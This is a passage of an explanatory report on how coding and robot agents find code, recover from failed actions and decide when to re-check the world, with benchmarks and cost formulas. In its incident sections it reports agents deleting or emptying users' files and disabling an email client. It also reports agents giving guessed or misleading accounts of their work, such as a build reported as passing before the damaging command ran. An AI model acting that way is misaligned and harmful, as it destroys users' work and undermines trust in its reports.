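These notes and maps are small stored models of the codebase, and the agent acts on them before it has looked at the files. If a team moves its payment code and forgets to update the map, the agent will start in the wrong folder. Instructions can also become outdated when the language model changes. Anthropic gives the example of a rule to split every large change into single-file edits, which may have kept an earlier model on track but would prevent a newer one from making coordinated edits across files. It advises teams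 to review their configuration every three to six months.

Such a model is manageable because it is small and leaves out most of what changes. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) tells developers to keep CLAUDE.md short, focus on the project's traps, and omit anything the agent can see from the files. Some useful knowledge is hard to get by looking. Shepard and Albrecht's *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) includes in this category the workflows that have led to wrong fixes in the past.

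For large codebases, Anthropic also recommends a language server, the program that lets a code editor jump from a function's name to its definition. It returns only the references to that function, while grep returns every line containing the same name. Language servers generally keep a record of the names in a project and update it as files change, which is a kind of index. Claude Code in a large company may therefore combine live search with several stored models, and Anthropic calls the design a hybrid.

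### Nine bugs in Kubernetes

In May 2026, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) published one engineer's comparison of the two designs on Kubernetes. The CNCF hosts this open-source project, which manages software across many computers and has several million lines of code. The engineer took nine bugs that contributors were still fixing and gave an agent only the description of each, in three set-ups. The first could see only snippets from an index that combined embeddings with BM25. The second had a full copy of the files and no index. The third had both but had to query the index first. All three used Claude Opus 4.6 with a limit of five minutes per bug.

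The averages below count tokens, the fragments of words in which a model processes text.

| Set-up | Time | Model calls | New tokens | Output tokens | Resent tokens | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index only | 1 min 16 s | 4 | 44,000 | 2,000 | 141,000 | 187,000 |
| Index, then files | 2 min 25 s | 8 | 27,000 | 3,000 | 234,000 | 264,000 |
| Live files only | 2 min 24 s | 6 | 23,000 | 4,000 | 162,000 | 189,000 |

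The index nearly halved the time but hardly changed the number of tokens. It brought in more text per query, while live search needed more calls, each of which resent the transcript. Using both was the most expensive because it took the most calls.

The engineer compared each fix with the contributors' own, grading whether it changed the right files in the right place, used the right mechanism, included suitable tests and was complete. On the two bug reports that named the exact file and function and described the correct behaviour, every set-up scored highly, with live search slightly ahead. Scores differed more on vaguer reports. For a bug involving stored container images, the compulsory index query led the agent to the code that evaluates policies before it wrote anything, which resulted in a better-designed fix. For another bug, the agent with only the index corrected one sorting routine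 but missed a second. The engineer concluded that combining live search with the index worked best, but only if the agent was required to query the index.

The comparison covered only nine bugs and one model, and some of the conditions favoured the index. One live-search session ran for the full five minutes and another finished three seconds short of that, so the time limit may have lowered the quality of live search's results. Because the queries were compulsory, the comparison also doesn't show what the agents would have done on their own. In early trials, agents with both options skipped the index whenever the bug report named specific files. Most importantly, the engineer had indexed the current version of Kubernetes, so the comparison could not test Anthropic's main argument that indexes become outdated.

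### Larger tests, and where an index wins

*ContextBench* (2026) covers 1,136 bug fixes and other changes from 66 codebases. Experienced developers marked the code that each change required, so an agent can be scored on what it read as well as on whether its change worked. Five agents, all using GPT-5, attempted a subset of 500 tasks. The file-finding scores below combine recall, the share of needed files that the agent found, with precision, the share of retrieved files that were needed.

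| Agent | Main way of finding code | Score for finding files | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Plain shell commands | 0.634 | 47.2% |
| SWE-agent | Special file-browsing commands | 0.544 | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | Special file-browsing commands | 0.463 | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | Graph of the codebase | 0.403 | 51.2% |
| Agentless | Embeddings | 0.390 | 45.2% |

The agent that used plain shell commands had the best balance of recall and precision in finding files, but the agent that used a prepared graph solved the most tasks. The agents differ in many ways besides search, so neither ranking isolates the effect of an index. On *SWE-Explore*, a benchmark with 848 issues from 203 codebases, agents that explore clearly outperform conventional retrieval. However, the benchmark's list of relevant code comes from what successful agents had read, which may favour agents that search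 in the same way.

Bhola and colleagues ran a cleaner test, changing only whether SuperCoder's index was on. Across 91 tasks, each attempted three times with Claude Opus 4.7, the agent solved 50.4% with the index and 41.9% without it. The index also reduced the cost per solved task from $2.84 to $2.30. The researchers work for the company that makes SuperCoder, but they published their results database and a list of every run they excluded. Against OpenCode, a separate agent built around text search, SuperCoder's advantage was smaller (50.4% to 45.3%) and could have been due to chance. A better live searcher could therefore do without part of what the index provided. Every task began with a newly built index, so staleness was again not a factor.

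Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues report the largest advantage for an index, in a test of 720 questions about 15 Python projects. Averaged over four models, an agent with an embedding index answered 65.2% correctly, while an agent using live search answered 46.2% correctly and cost more than twice as much per correct answer. The gap in accuracy was about 50 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash but between 5 and 11 for the other three models. The live-search agent also delegated its searches to a sub-agent, a second copy of the model that explores separately and returns only a summary. The handover between the two accounted for 41.8% of the live-search agent's failures, usually as a confident wrong answer. These results are therefore evidence against delegating the search at least as much as against searching live files.

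An index is therefore most worth building when the code changes slowly, people search it often, and their queries don't use the code's vocabulary. Xue and colleagues found that the encoder's remaining lead came from queries of that last kind. They also found that merging its ranking with BM25's worked better than using either alone. They tried to predict which method would do better on each query, but none of their attempts improved on the merged ranking.

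### Why finding the right file was not enough

The most common failure in the Kubernetes comparison was an incomplete fix. On a Windows networking bug, all three agents repaired the central fault but left out changes needed in other files. On a storage bug, the correct fix changed one function to pass on an error in a form its caller could recognise, and changed the caller to tolerate that error, but every agent suppressed the error where it arose. The two agents that could read the files saw that part of a fix was already in place and stopped early.

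Both kinds of search return only what the agent asks for, and an agent that believes it has finished doesn't search again. The code it still needs may look nothing like the bug report. In *CORE-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a change to the web framework Django that affected one chunk of code, although 58 chunks were relevant to getting it right. One of the stronger embedding models they tested scored 71.7 out of 100 on conventional code search and 20.3 on finding the code to edit. Those scores come from single queries, so an agent that can refine its search should do better. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) also includes cases in which the relevant file is a test or belongs to another module and has little in common with the query.

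Agents also fail to use code they have already found. In *ContextBench*, all four models tested looked at relevant code that they then didn't use in their fixes, and the loss was more than twice as large for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 as for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The SuperCoder results also fit this pattern. For changes that involved three or more files, the index raised the share of runs in which the agent's first five files included a correct one from 44.9% to 91.3%, but the share of tasks solved rose only from 36.2% to 42.0%. There were only 27 such tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain. Finding one correct file is also not enough for a change that involves at least three. To find the others, the agent has to search again, for example for everything that calls the function it has just changed, and it can use either grep or an index to do that.

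## How fresh observations help agents recover from change and failed actions

After an agent finds the right code, its attempt to change that code can still fail. The agent may lack permission, or someone else may alter the file in the meantime. Reading the result of each action gives the agent a chance to notice the problem before later steps build on it.

Suppose an agent has to add a column to a database table, write code that uses the column and then load some records. If the first command fails and the agent reads the error, it can correct the command and carry on. A plan-then-execute agent chooses all its actions before it reads the results of any of them, so it runs the later steps anyway and leaves code that uses a missing column. Someone then has to trace the problem back to the failed command.

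### What catching errors is worth

Suppose each step of a task goes wrong with probability e, and the agent catches and repairs a share c of its errors. If a single unrepaired error ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is

P(success) = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

An agent that makes errors on 1% of its steps will make two errors on average in a 200-step task. If it catches none of its errors, its chance of success is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If it catches and repairs nine in ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.1% per step and the chance of success rises to 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%.

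| Errors caught and repaired | 50 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 13% | under 0.01% |
| Half | 78% | 37% | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that catches nine in ten of its errors can therefore attempt a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success. This formula leaves out false alarms and retry limits, which the formula for the robot harness Thea includes.

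The calculation assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong, whatever happened before, and that the agent is equally likely to catch every error. Real errors tend to cluster, because some tasks are harder than others and one wrong belief can spoil several steps. Suppose the average error rate of 1% per step came from half the tasks having a 2% rate and the other half having none. The overall success rate over 200 steps would be about 51% if the agent caught no errors and 84% if it caught nine in ten, so catching errors would raise the success rate by about half as much as the calculation implies. Whether the agent catches an error also depends on why it made the error, since the same model acts and judges the result. For example, an agent that wrongly assumes a folder exists is likely to read an ambiguous reply as confirmation.

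Some errors are more serious than others. A failed search wastes a step, while a wrong deletion may be permanent. *LemonHarness Technical Report* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study, SABER, which found that only about 14–18% of an agent's steps are actions that change something. One wrong action of this type reduced the odds of success by 57–82%, compared with 7–15% for a wrong action that changed nothing. If a task had an 80% chance of success, the first type of error would lower it to 42–63%, and the second to 77–79%. An agent could therefore get much of the benefit of checking its actions by checking only those that change something.

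### Agents that have the loop but do not use it

The nine-in-ten figure is only an assumption, and agents can fall well short of it. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice that circumstances have changed and find another way to reach the goal. Each of its 227 tasks runs in a small simulated world with its own records and tools. When certain conditions hold, a hidden trigger changes the records or disables a tool, so the obvious plan stops working. For example, an agent buying the cheapest flight may find that prices have moved since it compared them. To confirm that each disruption mattered, one model wrote a plan that assumed nothing would change, and another ran it and verified that it failed. Some tasks become impossible after the change, and the agent passes these only if it recognises this and tells the user.

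Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 35.39% of the tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2, the strongest model with openly available weights, completed 32.16%, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini completed 12.92%. None of the models tested with eight attempts per task reached 50%, even though one success was enough to count. Newer models have since been released, so these scores are a poor guide to the best current agents. Hui and colleagues also retested four models with the triggers removed, so that the environment did not change, and this comparison may remain more useful. All four scored higher and their ranking changed considerably, so an agent's score in a static test did not reliably predict how it would cope with change.

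Hui and colleagues compared successful runs with failed ones and identified three recurring mistakes. In the one they describe as dominant, which they call stale-state execution, the agent carries on with its original plan after the environment has changed, repeating the same tool calls with similar arguments. One agent, for example, kept retrying a blocked route. In the second, the agent sees that something is wrong but misreads the cause, for example by treating a regulatory restriction as a technical fault. In the third, the agent adapts sensibly but stops too soon. One agent moved too few resources to where they were needed and never checked whether they were enough.

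These agents all ran an observe-act loop, but some failed to look, and others looked but drew the wrong conclusion. More frequent observation would help the agents that failed to look but do little for the others.

Training helped somewhat with both problems. Hui and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of similar tasks, and its score rose from 10.57% to 23.10%. They then had a language model edit the examples so that the agent diagnosed each failure, read the state again after a change and checked the final result. Training on the edited examples raised the score only slightly more, to 25.11%, but cut the average number of tool calls from 32.7 to 15.3. Fresh observations can evidently save an agent from repeated blind retries, but the editing also removed redundant steps, so re-observation doesn't explain the whole reduction.

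Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied what happens as tasks get longer. They worked in four settings: websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot that handles blocks. They lengthened the tasks by inserting extra steps that the agent could not skip or by joining several short tasks together, and collected more than 3,100 runs from agents using GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. One of their seven categories of failure covers disturbances in the environment and changes the agent does not detect. They give an example from each setting:

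- On a website, a page loaded slowly behind a pop-up banner. The agent assumed that it had reached Mark Johnson's profile and acted on another user's.
- In an operating system, a command failed because the agent lacked permission. The agent missed the error and issued further commands that depended on the first.
- In a database, someone had renamed columns. The agent went on writing queries for the old names.
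- In the simulator, a robot's gripper failed at random and dropped a block. The robot repeated the movement without looking to see where the block had gone.

In the operating-system case the information was already in the transcript, while in the database case the agent had to query for it. A harness could help in the first case by marking failed commands more prominently, but that would not help an agent that never checks whether the columns have changed.

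Wang, Bai and colleagues single out planning errors and forgotten constraints, rather than undetected changes, as the main obstacles in long tasks. They attribute 72.5% of the failures to four categories: the environment, misread instructions, bad plans, and early mistakes that later steps made worse. A language model assigned the categories from the agents' logs and agreed well with a human annotator on a sample of 40 failures.

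Their success curves also suggest that the independence assumption is wrong. Success stayed fairly steady as the first subtasks were added and then dropped sharply, whereas if every step carried the same risk, it would fall fastest at the beginning and then level off. The way they built the tasks may explain part of this pattern, since adding a subtask does not always add the same number of steps. But the pattern would also appear if agents became more error-prone as a task went on, and in that case a low error rate on short tasks would make forecasts for long ones too optimistic.

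### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta lost files while trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, dates the incident to 21 July and links to a news story, *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025). Gupta wrote an account, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, which readers quoted and disputed in a Hacker News discussion reproduced on the site frontpage.

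Gupta had asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents to another folder, "anuraag_xyz project". The agent issued a command to create that folder one level up, outside its working folder, then acted as though this had worked and told Windows to move everything there. According to a reader who examined the output, the move command moved only loose files, so the agent found the subfolders still in place and began moving them separately. When it later looked for the files and could not find them, it told Gupta that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that it had misinterpreted its move commands as successful.

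This only partly supports the usual account, in which the agent assumed that the folder existed. The word "likely" shows that the agent was guessing about the failed command afterward. Several readers pointed out that a language model asked to explain its own mistake produces a plausible story that may have little to do with what happened.

The explanation of how the files disappeared is weaker still. Gupta thought that, because the destination folder did not exist, Windows had renamed each file to "anuraag_xyz project", overwriting the one before, until only the last was left. He acknowledged that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had written the analysis with the help of AI. One reader replied that Windows refuses to move several files to a folder that does not exist. Another believed that Windows would have created the folder. A third noted that overwriting would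 have left one file with the folder's name, and that the output showed no such file. The agent's sandbox, which restricts it to its working folder, may also have interfered with the commands. Nobody in the discussion settled the matter.

Whatever the cause, listing the contents of the new folder before moving anything into it would probably have exposed the problem while every file was still safe. But the agent also told Gupta that its security restrictions prevented it from searching outside the project folder. If so, it could not inspect the place it was sending files to. It could see the original folder getting emptier, but that would happen whether the files were moved successfully or lost. It could have copied the files instead and kept the originals until Gupta confirmed that the copies were there.

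Later incidents suggest that when an agent checks its work matters as much as whether it checks. A user of Antigravity, another Google coding tool, reported one such incident in *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*. The agent ran a command that opened each file for writing, which erased it, before reading the text it was supposed to edit. The command affected about 54 files and left many with only a line break. The agent had reported a successful build of the software, but that build ran before the command, so it didn't show whether the software would still build afterward.

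If an action cannot be undone, an agent needs to check before it acts. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of cases in which its GPT-5.6 model had unexpectedly deleted files. In a statement quoted by Willison, Thibault Sottiaux, who works on Codex, described the most common cause. The model tried to change HOME, the setting that gives the location of the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the personal folder by mistake. This mostly happened when users had given Codex full access without a sandbox. Printing the value of HOME before the deletion would have exposed the mistake before any files were lost.

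An agent can also leave a job undone if it doesn't check the result. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that had no tool for deleting emails and disabled its whole email client to keep something confidential. The agent did not properly verify that the sensitive information was gone.

### When a tool's reply misleads

An agent that reads every reply carefully can still go wrong, because a reply is only a message about what happened. Suppose an agent sends a payment request and the connection times out. The payment may still have gone through, with only the confirmation lost. If the agent treats the timeout as a failure and tries again, the customer may pay twice.

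*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes three other ways in which an agent's information can be wrong. Many large online services store several copies of their data and update them at slightly different times, so an agent that checks immediately after a change may read an old copy and conclude that the change failed. A service may report that an action succeeded when only some of its parts did. Another program may change a record after the agent has read it, causing an action that was valid a moment ago to fail.

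Programmers of distributed systems, in which many computers work together over a network, have dealt with these problems for decades. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues applied two standard remedies from that field to agents. They placed a wrapper of ordinary software around each tool. Each wrapper includes the action's postcondition, a statement that must be true if the action worked. For recording an invoice, the postcondition is that the row exists and contains the right invoice number and amount. Checking only that the row exists could let a partly completed action pass.

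If a reply leaves the outcome unclear, the wrapper waits briefly and reads the record. It then does one of three things:

- If the postcondition holds, it reports success and does not retry.
- If the postcondition does not hold, it repeats the action.
- If it cannot tell, it does not repeat the action on that evidence.

Each request also carries an idempotency key, a code computed from the agent, the action, its contents and the approximate time. A service that supports these keys detects a repeated request and carries it out only once. The key is needed even after a check, because the check may have read an old copy.

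The experiment used a simulator and a small Google model, Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to create a customer record, mark it active and send exactly one welcome message. The other was to record an invoice. The simulator introduced faults at three levels. For example, a timeout followed 5% of requests at the lowest level and 35% at the highest. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues ran each combination 25 times, for 300 runs in all.

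| Task | Fault level | Success without wrapper | Success with wrapper | Duplicates without wrapper | Duplicates with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

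The duplicate columns give the share of runs in which the agent did something twice that it should have done once. The wrapper reduced this share in all six rows, and the reduction was statistically significant in four. The gain in task success was significant only for the customer task at the highest fault level.

At that level, the wrapped agent was scored as successful in every run yet produced duplicates in a fifth of them, so the test cannot have counted every duplicate as a failure. The postcondition given for the customer task covers the record's status and activation time but not the number of messages, though the task called for exactly one. A customer who received duplicate messages might not consider the run a success. Postcondition checks generally have this weakness, because someone has to write each one by hand and the agent can pass while violating any requirement the check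 omits.

The comparison also favours the wrapper. The unwrapped agent was told to retry failed calls without checking and to omit idempotency keys, whereas an ordinary agent might sometimes have checked on its own. The experiment therefore shows the harm of blind retries more clearly than the wrapper's advantage over a typical agent.

In a separate set of runs on the customer task, checking before a retry accounted for most of the wrapper's benefit, and the retry itself added nothing measurable. An agent that retried without checking succeeded in about 58% of runs and produced duplicates in about 42%. One that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% and produced duplicates in 20%. The full method, which checked and then retried if necessary, succeeded in about 72% and produced duplicates in 28%. The gap between the last two may be chance, since there were so few runs, but retrying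 does give each fault another opportunity to occur.

### Recovery on two robots

Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, gave OpenAI's o3 model control of two robots. Mobipick, an indoor robot with one arm, fetched tools from tables. Valdemar, an agricultural robot tested in simulation, drove between points in a garden and scanned plants. The model had tools for acting, reading a summary of what the sensors had found, and checking for unexpected events. Lima and colleagues describe the tests as a proof of concept and do not measure success rates.

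The robots recovered well from some interruptions. In one test, a user asked Mobipick for a tool to drive screws, and the robot chose the screwdriver. Its arm was about to hit the table, so the user pressed the emergency stop. The robot checked for events, found that it could not move the arm, and waited. After the user released the stop, it tried again to pick up the screwdriver. The user then said the power drill would be better, so the robot picked that up instead. In another test, Valdemar's battery ran low partway through a round of scans. The robot drove back to its shelter, recharged, and resumed the round where it had left off. The designers had not written a separate recovery program for these cases. The model chose the next actions using the new observations and its general instructions.

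However, Mobipick's checking was unreliable. It sometimes put objects down without verifying that there was room, even though its instructions required this. During a long task to move everything to one table, it relied on an old view of the table when setting down a box, which fit only because there was still plenty of space. Yet at the end of the same task, it drove back to another table to make sure nothing was left, which was not strictly necessary. The model also checked for events irregularly, sometimes several times in quick succession, and repeated changes to its instructions did not fix this.

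The Mobipick robot sometimes had to plan ahead to get the observations it needed. Its camera was on its arm, so it could not view a table while carrying a loaded box without tipping out the contents. When asked to take a loaded box from table 3 to table 2, it first went to table 2 and viewed the surface, then fetched the box. A robot that only reacted to what was in front of it would have picked up the box and then been unable to check where to put it.

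Even with better judgement, the model could check for events only between actions, because the harness ran one action at a time. If Valdemar's battery ran low just after it set off on a long drive, the robot might keep moving away from its shelter until the drive ended. Brooks's robots avoided this problem by using parallel layers. Lima and colleagues propose a similar solution, in which a monitor runs alongside the action and can interrupt it. Dividing a long drive into shorter stretches would also work, but it would require more calls to the model.

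## How often to look, and what each look costs

The robot Mobipick checked too little before setting down a box and more than it needed to afterwards. How long an agent can safely rely on a belief depends on how fast the fact changes, how serious a mistake would be and how much effort it takes to look.

### When to look again

Suppose a fact changes at random moments, r times per minute on average. The chance that it stays the same through a very short interval dt is 1 − r·dt, and multiplying these chances together over t minutes gives e^(−rt). If the agent last observed the fact t minutes ago, the probability that its belief is stale is therefore

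P(stale) = 1 − e^(−rt)

Now suppose the agent is about to take an action that will lose L if the belief is stale. Acting at once loses P(stale) × L on average. Looking first costs c and, if the look is reliable, avoids the loss. The agent should therefore look when

(1 − e^(−rt)) L > c

which is the case once the belief is older than

t* = −ln(1 − c/L) / r

If a fact changes once every 100 minutes on average (r = 0.01), the loss is 100 and a look costs 1, then t* = −100 × ln 0.99, or about one minute. The fact usually lasts much longer than that, but after one minute there is a 1% chance that it has changed, and a 1% chance of losing 100 is enough to justify a look that costs 1.

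| Average time between changes | Loss from a wrong action | Cost of a look | Look if the belief is older than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 100 | 1 | 1 minute |
| 100 minutes | 10 | 1 | 10.5 minutes |
| 1 week | 100 | 1 | 101 minutes |
| 100 minutes | 1 | 1 | Never look |

The rule applies only when the agent is about to act, since a stale belief does no harm until the agent acts on it. Under the rule, there is also more reason to look before a deletion than before a search, since L is larger for a deletion.

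This calculation leaves out a good deal, including the fact that readings can be unreliable. If a service returns an old copy half the time, a look prevents only half the expected loss, and the break-even age in the first example rises to about two minutes. So an agent with poor readings should look less often, unless it can find a better source or delay the action.

The agent makes many of the changes itself, so they are not random. Once it has edited a file, its earlier copy is certainly out of date, however recent. *CORVUS* (2026), a study of coding agents' transcripts, describes how these outdated copies mislead agents in later edits.

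Some looks also change the world. Opening an email marks it as read, and running a test may write records to a database, so c has to include these side effects. An agent also rarely knows r. It can estimate r roughly from a file's edit history, but a file with few past edits may be changing quickly now because a colleague started work on it this morning.

### Bold and cautious agents

Looking helps only if it can lead the agent to change its plan. To study how readily an agent should change plans, researchers used Tileworld, a simulated grid where a robot earns points by filling holes that appear and disappear. The 1990 paper *Introducing the Tileworld* proposed that the right strategy would depend largely on the environment.

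Kinny and Georgeff tested this with a simplified version in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). Their bold agents finished a plan before reconsidering it, while their cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents tended to do better when it changed quickly, because they gave up on holes that had vanished and noticed new ones. Longer planning times shifted the results in favour of the bold agents. The re-observation rule has the same pattern, with r as the rate of change and c as the planning time.

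A language-model agent faces a similar choice about when to rewrite its plan. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and search a graph it could only partly see. The agent received an observation at every step but, depending on the condition, wrote a new plan at every step, at fixed intervals or never. In both environments, it did best when it replanned at intermediate intervals.

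Paglieri and colleagues attribute the worse results of constant planning to instability. In the graph search, the agent that planned at every step backtracked the most, which suggests that it kept abandoning one reasonable route for another. Their formula for the drawbacks of planning therefore has a term for erratic behaviour as well as terms for tokens and delay. Delay cannot explain the worse results here, because both environments paused while the model wrote.

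A good plan can also save enough steps to offset the tokens used for planning, as in *PilotRL* (2025), where agents that followed a global plan took 30–40% fewer steps than ReAct agents on complex interactive tasks. But an agent has to recognise when a new plan is worth writing, and instructions alone did not teach models to do this. When Paglieri and colleagues told models to plan only when necessary, the models often planned either at every step or not at all. Training worked better. In Crafter, a trained 8-billion-parameter model slightly outscored the untrained 70-billion-parameter one (0.387 to 0.379) while writing 85% fewer tokens.

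### The cost of resending the transcript

The rule treats c as fixed, but for a language-model agent it rises as the task goes on, because each look normally means resending a longer transcript. If the first call contains b tokens and each round adds d more, the calls process b, b + d, b + 2d and so on. Together, n calls process

nb + dn(n − 1)/2

tokens. Let b be 11,000, which is roughly what Codex sends before any work begins, and let d be 1,000. Fifty calls then process 1.775 million tokens, although the last transcript is only 60,000 tokens long. A hundred calls process 6.05 million, more than three times as many, because the second term grows with the square of n.

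Caching makes most of this much cheaper. The provider stores its computation for the beginning of a transcript and reuses it if the next call begins with exactly the same text. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists December 2026 prices for Claude Opus 5.5 of $4 per million ordinary input tokens, $5 per million tokens that the provider processes and stores, and $0.20 per million stored tokens that it reuses. The table applies these prices to the example, leaving out the model's output.

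| Calls | Cost without caching | Storing new tokens | Reusing old tokens | Total with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $7.10 | $0.30 | $0.34 | $0.64 |
| 100 | $24.20 | $0.55 | $1.19 | $1.74 |

Caching cuts the bill by more than 90% here. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar saving in practice, in a case where 99.3% of the tokens sent to Claude Opus came from the cache and caching reduced the cost by 88.6%. But caching only shrinks the coefficient of the quadratic term, so the term still dominates the cost in a long enough session. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, found that reusing old tokens accounted for up to 73% of the cost in long sessions.

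They also found that, among sessions with similar amounts of text, those with more tool calls cost between 1.6 and 26 times as much. If reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, a text search late in a 100,000-token session costs as much as 10,000 new tokens, even if it returns a single line. An agent can save money by requesting several independent reads in one call, so that the model processes the old transcript once for all of them. This doesn't work when one result determines what to read next.

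*Context Has a Price* (2026) points out that a method that reduces the number of tokens can raise the cost. Deleting old observations can do this because the cache works only on an exact match from the beginning. Suppose a harness removes a 5,000-token file from near the start of a 100,000-token transcript. At the Opus prices, this saves a tenth of a cent on each later call. But the provider has to process and store the remaining 95,000 tokens again, which adds about 45 cents to the next call, so the agent would need more than 400 further calls to break even. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) warn that even a timestamp at the start of the instructions prevents reuse of everything after it.

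The cache also expires, by default after five minutes without use, so frequent looks can be cheaper. Suppose an agent with a 100,000-token transcript is waiting half an hour for a job to finish. If it looks only at the end, reprocessing the transcript costs $0.50. Eight looks, four minutes apart, cost about $0.16 plus the cost of whatever the model writes.

### Planning the calls in advance

A plan-then-execute agent avoids most of the resending. The best-known early example is *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), which was designed for answering questions. The model writes the whole plan in one call, with placeholders for results that do not exist yet. For example, the plan might be to find out who directed a film, call the answer E1, and then find out where E1 was born. Ordinary software runs the searches and fills in the placeholders. In a final call, the model reads the plan and the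 results and writes the answer. The model reads the instructions about twice, however many steps there are, and reads each result once instead of at every later step.

On HotpotQA, ReWOO used 1,986 tokens per question and answered 42.4% correctly, while ReAct used 9,795 and answered 40.8% correctly. Across six public benchmarks, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens. Xu and colleagues give the average gain in accuracy as an absolute 4.4%, but their scores show a gain of 2.6 percentage points. Either way, planning before seeing any results did not lower average accuracy on these tasks, most of which took two to five steps and concerned facts that did not change while the agent worked. By contrast, an agent fixing a bug often cannot tell which file to read next until it has read the first.

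More recent comparisons differ on how much planning first saves. *KAIJU* (2026) ran a plan-first agent and a ReAct agent on the same production system. The plan-first agent was faster on targeted queries (6.3 seconds against 11.3), complex ones (9.5 against 28.9) and computational ones (25.2 against 43.7). Part of its advantage came from using a smaller model for later stages, which is easier when planning and execution are separate. The ReAct agent also had extra instructions to persist when tools failed, which may have lengthened its runs.

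*Prefix Executability* (2026) tested a more careful design on airline and retail tasks, in which one component writes a plan and another checks it and can send it back for revision. This design used 7% to 27% more tokens than ReAct with all three models tested, and took 8% to 46% longer. Planning ahead takes little computation when the plan needs little checking, but making sure that the plan will work adds the computation back. Some designers accept the extra computation because they choose plan-then-execute for security.

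### Calls that agents did not need

In Xu and colleagues' tests, the model did worse on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, when it used tools to look things up. It answered 80.6% correctly with no tools, 66.6% with ReWOO and 59.4% with ReAct.

Newer models still call tools for questions they could answer unaided. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks at three levels of difficulty. The easiest level included naming the capital of France. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), models averaged 0.93 calls per simple problem, and access to tools lowered Gemini 3's score on these problems by 11.49%.

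When Sun and colleagues told Qwen3-4B that tools were expensive, it dropped calls it needed as well as ones it didn't, and each call avoided reduced accuracy about 2.5 times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones. But a simple classifier, trained on a model's internal activity just before it replied, could usually tell which tasks needed a tool, scoring between 0.89 and 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sun and colleagues then used the classifier to start each reply with a sentence on whether a tool was necessary, which reduced calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

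Waste is harder to define in longer tasks. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions. They judged that the agent could have left out 68% of all calls or merged them with others, and that 82.8% of the runs contained at least one such call. These judgements rely on hindsight. A search that finds nothing is removable once the answer is known, but the agent may have had good reason to try it. Ye and colleagues found that calls which added no information were the most common kind of waste and the least harmful. Wrong answers were more often accompanied by near-exact repeats of earlier calls, and by useful clues that the agent saw but never followed up.

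Rereading a file is sometimes useful too. In *CORVUS*, 834 of 3,207 file reads (26%) were of files the agent had already read. Typically, the file had changed, the agent was confirming an edit, or the earlier copy was hard to find in a long transcript. The rule would justify many rereads for the first two reasons. The third is a problem with finding things in the transcript, and rereading the file makes the transcript even longer.

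In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents four times on each problem. Agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same file much more often in the expensive runs, while accuracy levelled off at intermediate cost. Differences in problem difficulty cannot explain this pattern, because the comparison is between runs on the same problem. However, the agents may have re-read files because the run had already gone wrong.

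A harness can block some repeated commands. *Ledger*, the system in *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026), records what the agent has read and changed, and stops redundant commands before they run. This is safe if nobody else is editing the files. A colleague's edits would not appear in a record of the agent's own actions, so Ledger might block a read that would have shown them.

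Besides taking time and money, a look can be unwanted. In *OverAct* (2026), human reviewers judged 71.2% of 340 calls that went beyond a user's request to be unwanted. Most of the 340 calls gathered extra information related to the request.

### The gap between checking and acting

Even if an agent looks immediately before it acts, the world can change between the look and the action. The agent reads that a flight costs $280, the model takes a few seconds to produce its next output, and by the time the booking goes through the price is $340. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. Looking again does not remove it, because the price can change after that look too.

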